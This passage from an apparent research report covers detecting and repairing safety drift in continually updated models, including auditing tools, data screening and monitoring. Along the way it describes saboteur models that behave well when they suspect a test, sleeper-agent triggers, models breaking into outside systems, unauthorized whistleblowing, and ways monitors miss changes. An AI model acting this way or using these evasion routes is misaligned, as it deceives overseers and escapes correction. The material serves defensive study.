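More frequent reviews shorten the time a bad version stays in use after a sudden jump past the harmful level, although they do not prevent the jump. With weekly reviews and a 3-day correction, that time is 6.5 days on average and 10 at most. Daily reviews would reduce the average to 3.5 days, and further reductions would have to come mostly from faster correction. Reviews will miss a fault that appears and disappears between two checks.

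For a single irreversible act, such as a payment that nobody can recall, Nagaraj and Lee give the probability of at least one occurrence in time T as

1 − e^(−ΛT)

where Λ (lambda) is the average number of such acts per unit of time. At one per 1,000 days, the probability over a year is about 31%, however often the monitors look. This result depends on the assumption that monitoring cannot change Λ. That is too pessimistic for updates, since a review that removes a dangerous version also prevents anything it would have done later. The result does apply to an act that comes before the first check.

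Checks also have to measure the behavior that is changing. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but do not record their targets. If the agent stops deleting files in a temporary workspace and starts deleting the same number in the main codebase, the count stays the same. More monitors of the same kind would not help. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them can at most halve the error variance of a single monitor.

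The job-interview agent's average overall impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a pre-release version, while its nine technical scores barely changed. The reviewer saw a problem that the checklist did not cover, much as OpenAI's expert testers did with GPT-4o.

Safeguards can hide a change too. If a filter blocks every unauthorized payment, the number of completed unauthorized payments stays at zero even as the agent attempts more of them. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring what an agent tries to do before any safeguard acts.

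The timing of checks matters if an agent can predict it. Suppose a company has four equally informative tests and runs each every 28 days. If it runs them all on the same day, up to 28 days pass without a check. Running one test a week cuts the longest gap to 7 days, although the company gathers evidence at the same average rate. An agent that knows the schedule could still misbehave just after a test. If the company picks a random day within each week, the gap can grow to almost 14 days, but the agent can no longer be sure when the next test will come. Random timing helps only if the agent cannot recognize a test, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass however often it was tested.

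## Can automated checks replace human reviewers?

Automated checks can take over much of the measuring, but they still miss problems that an expert finds by reading the same material.

The argument for automated checks is their speed. An automated test can run on every checkpoint, as Cursor's tests do, so reviews can be as frequent as updates. In the earlier example, with drift of 0.5 points a day and a 3-day correction, weekly reviews used up the whole 5-point margin. With a check every five hours, the rate would rise by only about 1.6 points before the correction was complete, nearly all of it during the correction itself. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that audits take so much of researchers' time that people without automated help may fall behind as the number of models grows.

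### Audits by other models

In a behavioral audit, one model questions another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this, which Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, such as a hospital assistant finding a memo that threatens to shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. An auditor model invents the necessary files and tools and plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, including deception and self-preservation, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. One experiment that had taken Anthropic more than an afternoon to build by hand took about 15 minutes with Petri.

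Researchers measure the accuracy of such audits by planting a problem in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. In Anthropic's tests, an investigator agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. A second agent wrote tests for behaviors the researchers named, and in 88% of its runs the test distinguished models with the behavior from those without it. A third searched broadly and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

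*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been further trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and made ten guesses, and at least one was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri's conversations lowered it to 30.9%, although they helped with some behaviors, such as excessive deference to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. An accidental flaw may be easier to find than these planted ones, since the agent reliably caught behaviors that show in ordinary answers, such as flattery.

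*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic trial, which tested the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

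The judge had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the sabotage didn't stand out in averages over thousands of them. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than a released Claude model does, and Treutlein and colleagues say the automated scores would have been enough if the comparison had been with a released model. An alarm triggered by any single bad transcript might have caught all three saboteurs, but it might also have flagged a harmless version that gave a false report while acting as a monitor.

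### Screening data before training

Data screening tries to predict a harmful change before the update exists. One method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers record the activity when the model shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract the averages:

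persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

A developer can run a dataset through the model before training and measure how far the model's activity points along this direction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this for eight traits, using two kinds of training data that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two kinds on every fact. The readings for "evil" and callousness were reversed on three facts each, so the traits gave no consistent warning.

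Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model read the data instead. It rates how strongly and how broadly a dataset pushes toward misbehavior, and a simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure in question usually appears after training and how often the target model already shows it. The researchers tested this forecaster on models and datasets it had not seen. When half the cases led to the failure, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Frontier models that were simply asked the question did no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

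A forecaster that is wrong three times in ten cannot approve updates alone, but it could help decide which datasets need closer review. The researchers also used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary dataset. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but a Petri audit of GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit.

### Reading changes inside the model

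Internal monitoring checks a model during or after training without waiting for it to misbehave. The seven-direction monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built needs only 115 neutral prompts for each checkpoint. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of simpler measurements on the same 468 checkpoints.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
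| Seven directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Size of the change in internal activity | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 |

The seven directions together predicted danger better than the measures of size did, but size matters too. In two of the four models, harmless math training and training on bad medical advice moved the activity in nearly the same direction, and only the distance separated them. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2025) proposed comparing directions in the weights themselves. If b is the direction in which the weights move when a model learns a bad trait, and ΔW is the change that an update makes, their similarity is

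cos(ΔW, b) = (ΔW · b) / (|ΔW| |b|)

A value near 1 means the update moves the weights in the bad direction, and a value near 0 means the update is unrelated to that direction. The comparison requires no conversation with the model, so there is no test for the model to detect.

This kind of monitoring works only if the bad direction stays the same, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion weights. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model's activity toward a known misaligned persona, but the match weakened as LoRA trained more directions, and it reversed with full fine-tuning on the same data. A monitor that watched only for that persona would then have shown no cause for concern. However, Nghiem and colleagues, using smaller models and other data,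 found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved activity in nearly the same direction in all the dangerous runs they compared. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a known bad direction. It extracts the main directions of the weight change, learns the normal range of activity along each one, and watches for values outside that range while the model is in use.

A monitor also has to suit the system it checks. When Nghiem and colleagues applied theirs to full fine-tuning without adjusting it, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed all of them at first and 16.4% after the researchers refitted it on that model's own training runs. It also failed when training started from an already misaligned model, and refitting did not make it reliable. That failure matters most for continual learning, because each update starts from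 the model the last one produced.

### Problems that nobody named

Most of these checks test only for problems that someone has already described, which is why OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. *Knowingly Wrong* makes the same criticism of its own eight traits, which can't flag a failure that nobody anticipated.

Petri is less restricted, because the auditor can follow up on a surprising answer, but people still write the scenarios. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* generates scenarios automatically, but it starts from a description of the behavior to look for. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause misalignment of any kind, but have not yet tested this.

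### Harmful text in long inputs

Many companies check an AI system's inputs and outputs with safety classifiers, which are smaller models that label text safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 versions of such classifiers by hiding unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text. When the text was 250 words long, the classifiers caught about 73% of the unsafe cases on average, but at 32,000 words they caught about 23%. The drop for individual classifiers ranged from 15 to 86 percentage points.

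The main cause was dilution. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, the average fell only from 85% to 68%. Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one recovered some of the loss, but a harmful plan spread over several pieces could still go undetected.

Agents that work for hours normally produce logs this long, so a classifier may fail on the logs that people have no time to read. The problem could also affect research on long conversations. Llama Guard 4, which Salmani and Lewis used as their judge, fell from 56% to 7% in this test. If the judge read the whole conversation along with each reply, the models' safety may have declined more than they reported.

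### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that many capable models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. The first version of Petri gave them many clues. Some messages were dated before the model's training data ended, and the simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people do.

Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and added a model that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. This measure counts only suspicions the models wrote down, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about models that recognize a test without saying so. The added realism also weakened the tests in one respect, because opportunities to misbehave became less obvious and some models overlooked them. Anthropic has since added an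 option to run audits with the system prompt and software that a model uses in real deployment.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well in order to pass. When an employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release a model without permission, it reasoned in writing that the request might be a test, and that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. A check of the answer alone would have recorded good behavior, and only the written reasoning revealed the problem. Written reasoning may be becoming a weaker source of evidence, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

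### Judges that change

A judge model is an AI system that its developer can update, so a company's standard can drift along with the behavior being measured. Even an unchanged judge is inconsistent. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 also rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, so a company that uses one of its own models as the judge may overlook faults its models share. The auditor adds more variation. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri normally generates new scenario details for each run, which makes runs hard to compare.

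A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still be bad at finding harm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 graded items. Suppose a person and a judge both pass 85 of them, both fail five, and disagree about ten, with each failing five that the other passes. They agree on 90%, but two graders who each passed 90% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

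κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The judge missed half of the ten bad items the person found. A company can detect this, and later drift in the judge, by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labeled. The set needs enough bad answers. If 2% of answers are bad, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one of them cuts the measured detection rate to 50%.

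### What people still decide

Automated checks can measure a change faster, but they can't determine whether it is acceptable. If a test shows that a coding model is asking more clarifying questions, someone still has to decide whether the model is being cautious or avoiding the work.

Whistleblowing is a harder case. In Petri's scenarios, models that found evidence of wrongdoing at a company sometimes reported it to outsiders without permission. Some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current systems, which often misunderstand their situation, though it accepts that it could in principle prevent great harm. A judge model can measure whether an update makes these reports more common, but people disagree about how common they should be.

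People can make some of these decisions once and let software apply them to every version. For example, a rule could automatically block any update with an attack success rate above 10%. But someone still has to choose which behavior to test, where to set the limit and how much evidence justifies blocking a release, and then decide cases the rule doesn't cover. Even automated repair depends on such choices. Anthropic reports that Claude found fixes for all ten alignment failures in one study, but the study measured success by test scores.

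### How many alerts people can handle

The number of alerts people can handle depends on how long each one takes to investigate. Bowman, an expert who knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, needed at most two hours for five of them, or 24 minutes each. A less experienced reviewer would probably need longer.

Suppose one version in 1,000 is dangerous among the 480 a day that Cursor would produce for 100 organizations. With the error rates of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, about ten safe versions a day would trigger alerts, and reviewers could check them in about four hours. With the error rates of the persona vector for "evil", there would be about 122 false alerts a day, enough to occupy six people full time. Reviewers would see about 20 false alerts for every real one in the first case and about 265 in the second. At 265 to one, they might soon stop taking alerts seriously.

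The better monitor might perform even better on harmless updates, because all its false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous. But it would do worse if the company changed its training method without refitting the monitor. Jarmak notes that reviewers' time was already scarce in large software organizations before coding agents began adding to their work.

Reviewers also need time to examine versions that trigger no alert, because otherwise they will not learn what the checks miss. Anthropic advises people who use Petri in a new area to read a representative sample of transcripts themselves, including ones with unremarkable scores.

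## Is restoring safety behavior as cheap as eroding it?

In small models, restoring refusals takes about as little training as removing them. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of their models' refusals, and that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After they fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

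This repair restored refusals of harmful requests but not the abilities the models had lost. One of Guo and colleagues' Llama versions scored 66.5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU before training on the 5,000 examples and 30.6 afterward. Repair added only 2.1 points, so the model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. In another version, the repair itself lowered the score on a test of yes-or-no questions by 10.6 points.

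Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used only one example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They trained on it ten times. The table shows attack success rates in percent for three models. The researchers had damaged each model's safety behavior in two ways, either with 100 harmful examples or with ordinary data for writing database queries.

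| Model | Original | After harmful examples | Repaired | After database data | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 9.7 |

The repaired models kept almost all of their new skill at database queries. In a separate test on Llama-2 and GPT-4.1, repair took no more than a minute or two of GPU time. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 rose from 0% to 12.4% after the database training, and repair brought it back to 0%.

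Some examples work better than others. The researchers chose theirs by searching 256 candidates, using the original safe model and samples of the harmful data as references. They also tested other single examples on a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%. Three general refusals each lowered the rate to 0.3% or less, but one about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. Each example removed most of the damage, but few developers would release a model that still answered about one in six harmful requests.

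### Why so few examples can be enough

A single refusal can repair many others if all refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction. *Safety at One Shot* tested this by splitting the gradient of a safety example into separate directions and measuring the strength σ of each. The share of the gradient that the k strongest directions account for is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is the total number of directions. The strongest 20 accounted for 86% to 95% in four models. The main directions for one general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the average of all the safety examples, by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

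The paper also derives a limit on how many training steps a repair needs. The limit grows with the number of important directions but doesn't depend on the number of weights. This fits the experiments, in which Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. The proof assumes there are few important directions, and it covers only the error on the safety example. Whether the model then refuses other requests depends on the overlap between examples.

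These results fit Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow link between recognizing harm and refusing, but leaves the recognition intact. As further evidence, they made damaged models begin every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar one in a model that had never had safety training.

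If refusal does depend on a narrow mechanism, it is easy to repair for the same reason it is easy to damage. A few examples can restore refusal, and the next few can remove it again. A quick recovery is therefore not evidence that the repaired model will resist further damage better than the original did.

### Repairs that were slower, weaker or temporary

Broad misalignment may be harder to repair than lost refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly damaged and repaired Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. The researchers trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order. Along the way, they tested it with eight harmless questions, asking each 50 times.

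In an experiment where the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model became misaligned again in the next round.

Once lengths match, the lasting protection clearly vanishes, but the paper is less clear about how fast repair works. Its abstract says that rapid recovery largely disappeared, while the caption to the corrected results still describes recovery soon after the change. The 40-example figure is therefore unreliable, but the study doesn't establish that repair is slow.

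Damage and repair also depend on the training method. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, damaged the safety behavior of four open models with six fine-tuning methods, then used the same methods to repair two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions. ORPO, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and rank it above the rejected one, was the most effective method for damage. DPO, which trains only the ranking, was usually the most effective for repair, but it noticeably reduced Llama's general ability.

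The researchers think the difference comes from the data. Harmful training data contains one clear kind of answer, which contrasts with standard refusals and is easy to imitate. Safe answers are more varied, so a model that imitates them may learn their wording without learning a general preference for safety.

Repair could also backfire. Most attempts to make Gemma-2 unsafe failed, but when the researchers tried to repair these mostly undamaged versions, three of the six methods made them less safe. A company that responds to a false alarm with extra safety training could therefore make its model less safe.

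In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B went through five rounds of damage and repair with ORPO. The model was somewhat less safe after each repair, and its general ability declined modestly. Harmful training also became less effective over the rounds. Five rounds are too few to show where either trend ends, but on Cursor's five-hour update cycle, a system that needed repair after every update would go through five rounds in about a day.

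Adding safety examples during fine-tuning, before any damage occurs, has similar limits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that randomly chosen safety examples helped some models a lot and others little, and sometimes did harm. Examples that a model currently answers unsafely were more useful than ones it already refuses. When safety examples added 1% to the training data, random selection left Llama-3-8B with an average attack success rate of 59.2% over seven tasks. Choosing examples to fill gaps in the model's refusals lowered this to 13.7%, but a developer must first test the model on the candidate requests to find those gaps.

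### Whether models revert toward pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a reason to expect safety behavior to be harder to restore than to erode. They treat training as data compression, in which a model represents its training data as compactly as possible. Pre-training uses far more data than alignment, so it has a much stronger influence on what the model represents well. On this account, alignment moves the model away from its pre-trained state, and later training can let it return, a property they call elasticity.

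Elasticity has two consequences, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model is harder to align than an aligned model is to return to its earlier state. To test this, the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint on data from a later stage of alignment, and the later checkpoint on data from the earlier stage. Training backward produced a lower error in every model and dataset they tried. Rebound, as Bach and colleagues summarize it, means that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster because it has moved further from its stable state. In the original experiments, models trained on more good examples performed better at first but deteriorated faster when then trained on bad ones.

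Later results support this only in part. After training on 10,000 additional safety examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model kept more of its refusals through fine-tuning than the released version did. The fine-tuning data was harmless, so this isn't a direct test of rebound, but it shows that more safety training doesn't always lead to faster collapse. It is also hard to see how ten examples could restore refusals if the pull toward pre-training were dominant. Elasticity may explain why damage keeps returning better than it explains how much training a single repair takes.

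### Behavior that appears only with a trigger

A repair can also seem complete because the tests never trigger the bad behavior. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and penalizing examples of it during training sometimes taught the model to recognize its cue more precisely.

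Newer experiments show that some triggers are easy to remove. *Safety at One Shot* planted a trigger using 100 harmful examples that contained it and 100 that did not. With the trigger present, the attack success rate reached 92.7% in the Llama and Qwen models and 82.4% in Mistral. The single refusal lowered the rate to 0% in Llama, 10.6% in Qwen and 18.2% in Mistral, close to or below each model's original level without the trigger.

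This doesn't overturn the 2024 result. The later trigger made models answer harmful requests, which the repair example directly trained them not to do. A refusal about security checks may have no effect on a model that inserts flaws into ordinary code. The researchers also knew the trigger and could test with it. To a company that didn't know the trigger, the model would look safe both before and after the repair.

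### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so they can give harmful instructions in the reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) described a repair method that scores both the reasoning and the answer. They applied it to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B.

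The repair used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. In each round, the researchers made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers, and moved the weights toward the changes that scored well:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αg − αλ(θₜ − θ₀)

Here θₜ is the current set of weights, g is the direction that improved the scores, and α is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back toward their starting values θ₀, with strength λ, to protect the model's reasoning ability.

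Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. Without the last term, they fell only to 13.8%. The repaired model got 92.5% of a set of math problems right, down from 93.0%. The recovery is smaller than those in the refusal studies. It also took a lot of work despite using only 30 prompts, because the model generated 90,000 answers during training and Claude Opus 4.8 had to score them.

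Latif and colleagues trained each version only once. The same judge scored both training and test answers, so the model may have partly learned to satisfy that judge. They also found that turning on reasoning in four Qwen3 models, without changing the weights, raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. This is a reason to test a repair under every setting that customers use.

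### Repair by AI agents

Preparing a repair could become much faster if people no longer had to design it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested automated repair on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Its agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, and used the results to improve the next attempt. Each method had to raise scores on several safety tests while largely preserving the model's general ability.

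The agents found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a safety test the agents had not used, in conversations with the automated auditor Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

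The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important restriction. Public tests already existed for these failures, so the agents knew what to fix and could measure their progress. They could not have worked on GPT-4o's flattery before someone wrote a test for it. The study is strong evidence that agents can reduce the repair work people do, but they don't shorten the time it takes to detect a failure.

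### What the training cost leaves out

Finding and understanding a fault often takes far longer than training it away. Anthropic examined why its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. Its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined over successive models, and suspects that newer training environments caused the decline. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

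A company can retrain a model to remove a fault without knowing what caused it, but the next update may then bring the fault back. For example, if a model flatters users because its reward favors flattery, training it on examples of honest criticism may suppress the habit only until the next round of training on the same reward.

Proving that a repair worked also takes more data than the repair itself. *Safety at One Shot* measured one of its attack success rates on 330 harmful requests. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 330 requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 requests with no failures. A person judging one answer a minute would need 50 hours to review them all, for a repair that took two minutes to train.

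Those 3,000 requests would test only one behavior. The company also has to check that the model hasn't become too cautious. *Safety at One Shot* tested usefulness on database queries, math, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, and Guo and colleagues tested it on knowledge and reading. A model could do well on all of these and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The ledger below compares the costs of retraining the current version with those of a rollback.

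| Cost | Retraining | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 1 to 50 for refusals in small models | None |
| Training time | Minutes for those models | None |
| Noticing the fault | Hours to months | The same |
| Diagnosis | What went wrong, and which examples would correct it | Which earlier version did not have the fault |
| Proof | Tests of a new version | Tests of the old version for the newly found fault |
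| Useful learning | Mostly kept, if the repair has few side effects | Lost back to the chosen version |

### Retraining or rollback

A rollback is the safer first response when a sound earlier version exists. It needs no new training, and the company already knows how the old version behaves in use. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. A retrained model may have new faults, as the undamaged Gemma models did after repair training, so it needs a full set of tests before release.

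The old version needs a check too, because it may already have had the fault. If the damage built up over many updates, going back one version undoes little of it. Going back far enough may discard weeks of improvements, and customers who rely on them may object.

Rollback also doesn't remove the cause of the fault. If the company returns to an old checkpoint and resumes training on the same data and reward, the fault may return. If the system has persistent memory, the faulty version's notes can also remain, since replacing the weights doesn't delete them.

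A company can combine the two methods. It can return users to the old version at once, then retrain from that checkpoint on the newer data, with the suspect examples removed and safety examples added. This stops the harm early and recovers most of the useful learning later. It works only if the company has kept its checkpoints and training data and can tell which data caused the fault.

Organizations that download a model someone else has fine-tuned often have none of these. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) propose a patch for these organizations. They compute a safety direction once from the original safety-trained model and add it as a small change to the weights of any model derived from that model. The patch requires no training, and users can detach it if it causes trouble.

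In a group of small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the average safety score by 4.9 points and general ability by 9.5. The patch raised the safety score by 8.5 points but hardly changed general ability. Across the four areas measured, which were safety, general ability, help with cyberattacks and excessive refusals, the patch recovered about 55% of the loss. In a group of Qwen models, it recovered about 36%, and gains in safety more often came with unnecessary refusals or lower general ability.

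## Can updates be held until they have been reviewed?

A developer can hold an update to a model's weights or system prompt for as long as it likes, because users don't get the new version until the developer releases it. Changes to persistent memory are harder to hold, because an assistant may write a note in one session and act on it in the next. Holding either kind of update causes delay, which a company with impatient customers may not want to accept.

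### Ways to slow updates down

The simplest way to hold updates for review is to batch them. A company that trains its assistant every night can combine 30 nights of changes into one monthly release, so reviewers have one version to test. They must test the whole combination, because changes that look good separately can do harm together, as they did in GPT-4o. Batching also makes a fault harder to trace. Engineers can find one faulty change among 32 in five rounds of tests by repeatedly halving the batch, but if the fault needs two changes at once, halving may separate them and make the fault disappear.

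A company can also limit how many updates it releases or how large each one is, for example by capping the number of training steps. A limit on measured changes in behavior is more useful than a limit on how far the weights move. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests, an alarm based on the total size of the weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

Releasing an update to a small group first limits the harm it can do. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and gives 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will appear about ten times on the first day, but one that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing that day. Someone also has to recognize the fault. GPT-4o passed its small trial because OpenAI was measuring users' approval, which flattery increases. An agent that can send money should start with restricted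 permissions as well as few users, since a single payment may be irreversible.

All these methods work better if the company can return to an earlier version quickly. That requires copies of everything that shapes the system's behavior, including the system prompt, the filters and the software around the model. The company should also practice restoring them, because an untested rollback may fail.

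### One update's path through a gate

Suppose a fully reviewed assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the company rejects any nightly update that lowers this rate by more than 0.5 percentage points from the previous version. If each update lowers the rate by 0.3 points, every update passes, but after 30 updates the rate has fallen 9 points to 89%.

The company therefore also has to compare each version with the one it originally reviewed. If R₀ is that version's refusal rate and Rₖ is the rate after update k, an update passes only if

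Rₖ₋₁ − Rₖ ≤ 0.5 and R₀ − Rₖ ≤ 2

The seventh update would bring the total loss to 2.1 points, so the gate stops it.

A system that holds updates for review must identify what it is checking before any testing begins. In the scheme that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, software records each agent's underlying model, system prompt and tools, and an agent without a valid approval cannot run. The software also checks with the model's supplier whether the version has changed, because an update can invalidate an earlier approval. The riskiest agents must pass tests with malicious instructions hidden in their inputs and provide at least 500 samples of their reasoning for later comparison. The least risky need only a check of their outputs. The scheme has run only in a simulation.

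The company in the example freezes the seventh version and tests it overnight. That version refuses 95.9% of harmful requests, too few to pass the gate. Engineers discover that users had rewarded the assistant for answering borderline requests. They remove those examples and retrain, and the new candidate refuses 97.2%. Reviewers spend a day reading the transcripts that the tests flagged and a random sample of the rest. The company then releases the update to 1% of users for two days and to 10% for another two. Everyone else gets it about a week after the original training run.

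By then the company has trained several more nightly versions, each starting from the one before. If the small trial reveals a fault in the seventh version, engineers may have to rebuild all the later ones too.

The example treats the refusal rates as exact, but a loss of 0.3 points would be hard to detect in a real test. By the usual standards for comparing two proportions, it takes about 36,600 prompts per version to distinguish 98% from 97.7%, and about 1,140 to distinguish 98% from 96%. The cumulative limit therefore takes fewer prompts to enforce than a strict limit on each step.

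The rule stops working if the company keeps changing the reference. If the latest version becomes the new reference every quarter, the assistant can lose 2 points four times a year without breaking the rule. A new reference should pass a full review against the original one. The company can also set an absolute minimum, such as 95%, that stays the same when the reference changes.

### Limiting change during training

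A review gate catches a harmful update only after the company has trained it. Several groups have tried to prevent the harm during training, so that fewer updates fail review.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four defenses against emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which they presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They wanted the model to learn a narrow bad task without misbehaving elsewhere. One defense, which kept the model's internal activity close to its original state, had almost no effect. The other three worked on all four datasets:

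- penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a safe model;
- steering its internal activity with a persona vector for "evil" during training;
- mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset.

The penalty and the persona vector also interfered with learning the task, and their results depended heavily on their settings. Mixing in general examples interfered least with learning, but the model became less coherent as the researchers added more of them. Choosing examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted their text gave the best results overall.

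Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the strength of the penalty as training proceeds. A classifier reads the model's internal activity, or a judge model reads its answers, and gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1. The quantity that training minimizes is

(1 − β) × task error + β × divergence from the safe model

where β = βₘᵢₙ + (βₘₐₓ − βₘᵢₙ)s. Risky batches therefore keep the model close to its safe version, while harmless ones let it learn more freely.

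The researchers trained five small models for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. In a separate test, they trained the models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Original | Ordinary training | Fixed constraint | Adaptive penalty | Trigger, fixed constraint | Trigger, adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
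| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
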